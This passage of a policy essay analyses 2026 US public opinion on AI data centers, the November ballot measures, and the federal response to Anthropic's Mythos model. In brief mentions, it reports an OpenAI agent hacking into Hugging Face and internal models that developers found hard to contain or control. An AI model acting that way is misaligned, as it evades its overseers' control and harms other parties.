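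Fear was higher, however, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. In late 2024, 49 percent of them feared that it would end the human race, compared with 36 percent of all adults, according to MarketingProfs. People who follow AI closely were also the most likely to have heard how much money depended on it. Regular users were more positive about AI in general. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51 percent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27 percent a negative one. Enjoying a product may do more to change how people feel than living in a growing economy does.

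The comparison by party is the most interesting because the climate polls suggest that a threatened cost affects voters mainly through their party's leaders. From 2021, Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats, but the gap had closed by June 2025, when Pew found 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats more concerned than excited (reposted by prorevnews in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). By September 2026, 76 percent of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Pew and AP-NORC asked different questions, so their results don't measure a trend exactly, but Republicans had clearly gone from being the more worried party to the less worried one.

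Republican voters may have been following Trump, who praised AI as the source of American growth, but the gap had closed before he began making that argument in public. People also often trust a technology more when their party is in charge of it. Trump opposed a slowdown because of China as well, and his supporters could have found that argument more persuasive than GDP figures. In any case, the effect was limited. Most Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast, and in Gallup's survey their trust in companies to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 percent in a year, the largest drop of any political group.

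### The costs people could see

Voters may have learned from the boom about the costs of building AI rather than the costs of restraining it. Higher electricity costs show up on a household's monthly bill, while AI's contribution to GDP is harder for the household to see. In a poll summarized in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29 percent said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, 24 percent said blackouts and 21 percent said job losses. Only 12 percent would support a data center that raised monthly energy prices by $50.

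People living near the sites also complained about demand for water, the large amount of land used, and noise from generators and cooling systems (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Worry about AI's effect on the environment grew over the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

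In late 2025, the village council of Lordstown, in northeast Ohio, was trying to block a proposed $3.6 billion data center, although the region had lost 40 percent of its manufacturing jobs in two decades. Niquette and Cook (2025) report in *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* that the developer promised about 1,600 jobs at the peak of construction but only 120 permanent ones. It also offered $10.8 million for water infrastructure and contributions to a community fund. Council president Robert Bond said he saw no advantage in tying up large industrial acreage for 120 jobs. A 78-year-old resident told the council that he could not afford a bigger electric or water bill.

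Many people in Louisiana made their living from oil at the time of the oil spill, whereas the developer in Lordstown would have invested $30 million for each permanent job. A data center can therefore matter a great deal to national investment figures while giving its neighbors little reason to protect it.

Leicht argues more broadly that the benefits of a technology like AI reach people through growth, tax revenue and investment returns, which are hard to trace back to it, while people can see a layoff or a construction site directly. Gene Sperling, who advised President Biden on the economy, told Bloomberg that Biden and Kamala Harris had the same problem in 2024. They campaigned on large investments in electric cars and clean energy, but voters were more concerned about the cost of living.

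Distrust of wealthy companies made the bargain look worse. In Texas, a sales tax exemption for data centers was on course to cost the state $3.3 billion, according to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters saw officials who were closing their schools "giving billions to data centers". From that point of view, AI was taking money out of the economy rather than supporting it.

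By late August 2026, 51 percent of Americans thought building new data centers was bad for the country and 20 percent thought it was good, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). Local opposition had begun to interfere with the boom a year earlier. Data Center Watch, a monitoring group run by an AI security company, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all earlier quarters since 2023 combined. Developers probably spent much of that money elsewhere or later, so the total does not measure lost investment.

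### The votes of November 3, 2026

In the midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers on nearly all of them. The pollster Alex Lundry, who built a website to track the results, counted 47 measures, and the side favoring restrictions won 46. His *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) puts that side's share at 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes.

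The measures ranged from advisory questions to bans. Ohio had 21. In Alhambra, a California city of 80,000, about 83 percent of voters chose to lock in the city's ban, and several towns in Maine approved pauses. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves the right to approve or reject any development costing more than $450 million on a former car factory site. A developer had proposed a data center campus there, which would cost about $8 billion according to Ballotpedia (2026).

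The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. The ballot did not mention data centers. Lundry found that restrictions won an average of 76 percent of the vote where the ballot mentioned data centers and 64 percent where it didn't, which suggests that many voters disliked data centers in particular, not just large buildings.

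These votes took place where residents had already organized against a project or feared one, so opposition was higher there than in the country as a whole. National polls still found a large majority opposed. In October, 63 percent of voters told CNBC they did not want an AI data center nearby and 13 percent said they would support one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

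It is less clear how much the issue decided those races. In exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Yet only 3 percent had named them as the country's top issue in the NBC poll. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests that attacking data centers no longer set anyone apart because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Many voters evidently held strong views about data centers without ranking them above prices. Pollsters had found the same difference between strength of opinion and salience on pollution.

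### Whether the opposition was about AI risk

Most of the evidence suggests that voters were objecting to something other than severe AI risk. Lundry concluded that the election was about affordability and that data centers were the part of it voters could see. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes a revolt against technology oligarchs. In Monterey Park, California, 88 percent of voters approved a citywide ban on data centers in June 2026. Supporters had presented it as a way to protect air, drinking water and utility rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

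The CNBC poll most clearly separates views on AI development from views on local data centers. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. But only 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 40 percent would oppose it. Many of them wanted the technology but did not want a data center nearby. A person could also fear losing control of AI but see no point in blocking a single data center.

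The national moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is more closely linked to AI risk. McGuire describes it as a halt to data center construction until strong regulations are in place, so it would use the buildout as leverage for rules on AI. Leicht credits AI-safety advocates with introducing the two politicians to the subject early and influencing what they said about it. But he thinks they would have turned against AI anyway, because opposing it fits their larger argument that unrestrained corporations threaten the public. He considers the proposal ineffective and thinks it has almost no chance of passing.

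In an October 2026 poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of residents of Ohio, an industrial state, favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, Trapnell reports. Such a ban would cost the AI industry far more than California's or New York's disclosure laws. Most supporters were probably not motivated by fear of human extinction, but their support is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public had come to fear the cost of slowing AI down.

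### Whether voters knew they were giving up growth

A vote against a data center would be strong evidence against the economic explanation if the voters believed their vote would make the country poorer. Most of them probably didn't, since more than twice as many Americans thought new data centers were bad for the country as thought they were good. Sacks had argued in May that growth was popular even if AI was not, but that helps the industry only if voters think the growth comes from AI.

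They were not convinced that AI would help them personally either. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports a poll of 1,604 adults from late May and early June 2026. The most common answer, given by only 28 percent, was that AI would affect their own lives somewhat positively. Another 19 percent expected a somewhat negative effect and 16 percent a very negative one. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports that more people expected AI to harm them than to benefit them over the next 20 years. These questions concern AI itself rather than the investment in it, so a person who expects to lose their job to AI could still be glad that the investment has helped their pension.

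Local votes also put very little national growth at stake. If one town turns a developer away, the company can build in another, and the town's residents keep whatever the boom adds to their savings. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn the rezoning of roughly 546 acres for data centers, but the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart months before, so they weren't giving up a project. Lordstown's council did know how many jobs and how much tax revenue it was refusing, and decided they weren't worth the land, but it was weighing the village's budget rather than national growth.

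The national cost of rejecting data centers became easier to see after the election. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new Democratic governors to slow construction, and a video CBS News ran with its exit polls linked a plunge in share prices to the rejection of data centers. This was a rare chance for voters to see investors react to a popular restraint on the boom, though the votes may not have caused all of the fall. On November 23, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* still found a clear majority against having a data center nearby.

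## The US response to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026

In the spring of 2026, a specific danger from AI appeared while AI investment accounted for about a third of US economic growth. If fear of losing that growth made officials unwilling to restrain AI, one would expect them to do little even when the danger was plain. Congress passed no legislation in response, and President Trump signed only an order with voluntary measures. But for a few weeks that summer, his administration restricted two companies' releases of their best models.

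### Mythos and the banks

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and said it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company feared that hackers could use it against critical infrastructure, so it gave access only to selected partners, including financial institutions. OpenAI soon offered a model with similar abilities to a limited group.

The threat to banks brought in officials who had not been running AI policy. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Bessent's concerns also persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to help reopen talks with Anthropic.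 The company had fallen out with the government that winter because it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, then suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, which would have been more expensive than any restraint the government later adopted. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

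The White House was already controlling Mythos informally. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House, citing national security, stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access.

### The draft and the signed order

By May 20 officials had agreed on a draft executive order and invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

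Most of the draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduced, told agencies to strengthen the government's own computer defenses. The section on new models had three steps:

1. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
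3. The government and the developer would together choose the partners that got early access, so that they could protect critical infrastructure.

The order Trump signed on June 2, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is almost the same as the earlier version. The important difference is that the review period fell from 90 days to 30. Both versions make participation voluntary, and both rule out mandatory licensing in identical words.

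Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, with securing the voluntary framework and the shorter period. It says he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the language against licensing. The May draft was already voluntary and contained that language, so they either won these points before May 21 or defended them afterward against officials who wanted mandatory testing.

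White House advisor Sacks called the shorter, 30-day review period a "game changer" because AI labs could now comply without delaying their releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that technology companies had asked for 14 days.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accept that the 90-day wait was a real disadvantage, because a lab that took part would release its model later than one that didn't. They cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, so a lab that waited that long might have found its new model already out of date. But any lab could decline to take part, and the draft didn't stop companies from training models or building data centers. It therefore threatened the competitive position of participating labs much more than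 national growth. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favored it.

### Why Trump changed his mind

Trump's main public reason for postponing the executive order on AI was China. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He also cited the economy, saying that AI was bringing in "a lot of jobs" and that the order "could have been a blocker", according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* (2026).

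That second remark appears in *Silicon override* (2026), a syndicated *Washington Post* report that also gives the best evidence that Trump heard the growth argument in private. Three people familiar with the conversations said technology leaders had warned him that the review system could inhibit a technology "at the heart of the U.S. economy". The report names Sacks, xAI head Elon Musk and Meta head Mark Zuckerberg. Musk replied that he had spoken to Trump only after the president declined to sign the order, and that he still didn't know what was in it. Meta also said Zuckerberg's call came afterward. Sacks's influence is better established, since several news organizations reported his call to Trump.

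Sacks reportedly told Trump that reviews could delay even minor updates, slow American companies and make the country lose the AI race to China. He reportedly also feared that the voluntary system would become mandatory in practice, or that a later administration would abuse it. Officials who had worked on the order answered that it would not delay minor updates or bind future presidents. Some of them were surprised, because Sacks had told them earlier that week that he could live with the order.

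Other people gave simpler explanations for the cancellation. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something wanted by "doomers" (people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe). Gizmodo mentions reports that Trump canceled because the most prominent chief executives couldn't attend.

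Growth was one of the reasons, but China came up more often, and none of the reported arguments concerned share prices. Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days later, which suggests that he was worried about slower releases, whether because of China or the economy, rather than opposed to regulation on principle. He may also have needed to sign something, because days before the canceled ceremony his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters had urged him to require tests of powerful models before release.

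The White House's official summary of the signed order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasized innovation, security and global leadership. It did not mention jobs or economic growth, although the order itself opens by crediting Trump's deregulation with "tremendous technological growth and economic investment in AI".

Sacks kept making the economic case after the signing. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he warned against "an FDA for AI" and answered fears of job losses by pointing to the 172,000 jobs the economy added in May, saying "a lot" of them were because of AI. That was probably a large exaggeration. Furman's model implies roughly half a million jobs, which, spread evenly from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026, is a little under 20,000 a month, or about a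 tenth of the May figure.

In the same interview, Sacks called AI "the new climate change", a supposed catastrophe with very little evidence behind it. This looks like solution aversion, though his doubt could just as easily have come before his dislike of regulation. But he accepted that Mythos was on the level of a cyberweapon.

### The models that the government held back

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both off for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the government "effectively withdrew a technology globally" through a secret letter sent without warning.

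The department used its export powers, but its reason was safety, at least in the sense of protection from hackers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that the order came after Amazon's chief executive warned Bessent. Later that month, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners.

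| Action in 2026 | Could the company refuse? | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Draft order, canceled May 21 | Yes | Government access for up to 90 days before other trusted partners |
| Order signed June 2 | Yes | Government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Commerce Department order, June 12 | No | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users |
| Pressure on OpenAI, late June | In principle | OpenAI launched Sol to about 20 approved partners |

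Saif Khan, who had advised the Commerce Department under President Biden, called the result "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" that would soon hurt companies' profits. He thought it far more damaging than anything Biden had envisioned. An unnamed AI executive compared it to European licensing. Both had reasons to criticize Trump's approach, but the complaint is notable because executives had backed him hoping to avoid regulation.

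The restrictions were short-lived. On June 26 the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies. By mid-July Anthropic's paying customers could use Fable 5 again, and OpenAI's new models were widely available.

The June 12 order is nevertheless the closest the United States came to a costly AI-safety policy. It was binding, concerned a dangerous ability, and took away a product people were using. But it lasted only weeks, and Anthropic's other models remained available, so few households could have noticed any effect on prices, jobs or savings.

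### Whether fear for growth still restrained officials

There is a good case that economic dependence on the AI boom limited the US response to Mythos. CSIS concludes that the administration was still reluctant to regulate a booming industry, and that the June 2 order would probably change little because the main developers had already agreed to government testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that a voluntary system was the most that AI policy could achieve under this administration, not a first step. On this view, the administration only requested 30 days' notice even though the model had alarmed the country's largest banks.

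Others saw a real change in the same order. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach, and Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, read it similarly. That order alone is weak evidence for their view, but the June 12 order is much stronger evidence because it shows that the administration would block a leading company's most valuable products while the boom was making a record contribution to growth.

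The companies' reaction is also hard to reconcile with Lindblom's theory, in which officials fear what business might do. An adviser to several large AI labs said the labs seemed to be "walking on eggshells" for fear that pressing the White House for clearer rules might bring new export controls. They evidently did not think the economy's dependence on AI protected them.

But the theory is mainly about investment, which these measures did not restrict. A company that has to delay a model by a month will probably keep building data centers, so officials could restrict releases without expecting a crash. Economic dependence on AI may have kept them from considering limits on training or construction. Or they may have had no reason to consider such limits, since they were worried about hackers and could address that threat by controlling who used the models.

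Officials were also partly protecting the economy from AI, so 2026 is not as clear a test as it seems of how economic dependence on AI affects concern about its risks. They chose the Treasury to lead the coordination of repairs to vulnerable software, rather than the agencies with the most cybersecurity expertise. CSIS attributes this partly to the importance of protecting the financial sector. A danger that did not obviously threaten banks, such as a model that deceives its developers, might have received much less attention.

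Khan offered another explanation for the severity of the June measures. The administration had dismissed the risks for so long that it had neither hired experts nor prepared a process, so it improvised when the danger arrived. On May 26, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without an orderly process the White House would overreact to the next threat. By late June, industry representatives were asking for formal rules. In this case, the effort to protect the industry from a light rule had left it exposed to a more burdensome one.

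### How the order worked

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and presented it to selected companies on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, which developers don't release for others to download and run. A covered model must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who used it. Several officials, rather than a single office, would run the review.

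The White House did not publish the framework. Companies at the August meeting were not allowed to scan or photograph it, so they were largely working from memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September. One source summarized the definition of a frontier model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, a gap that drew attention after an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

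That month a coalition of groups asked the administration to release its framework for testing AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could let them shape the rules in their own favor. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

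A secret, voluntary framework imposes no burden that the public could notice. It also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether officials have softened a review to protect a company's business, which makes the influence of economic dependence harder to detect from then on.

### Calls for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went much further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in Reason, the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. This is the most expensive kind of restraint. The bill had not become law by early December. Reason objected in its headline that the bill would criminalize existing AI, a complaint more about the bill's breadth than its effect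 on growth.

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Many of these employees presumably owned shares in their companies, so they had much more to lose from a halt than ordinary investors.

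OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back. The companies did not cite the cost to the economy in their responses.

There is little sign that falling share prices changed anyone's position either. CBS News linked a plunge in share prices to the November votes against data centers. The administration still tightened its controls on AI chips afterward, which could cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars. Casar called for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Newsweek reported that in early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again urged a pause.
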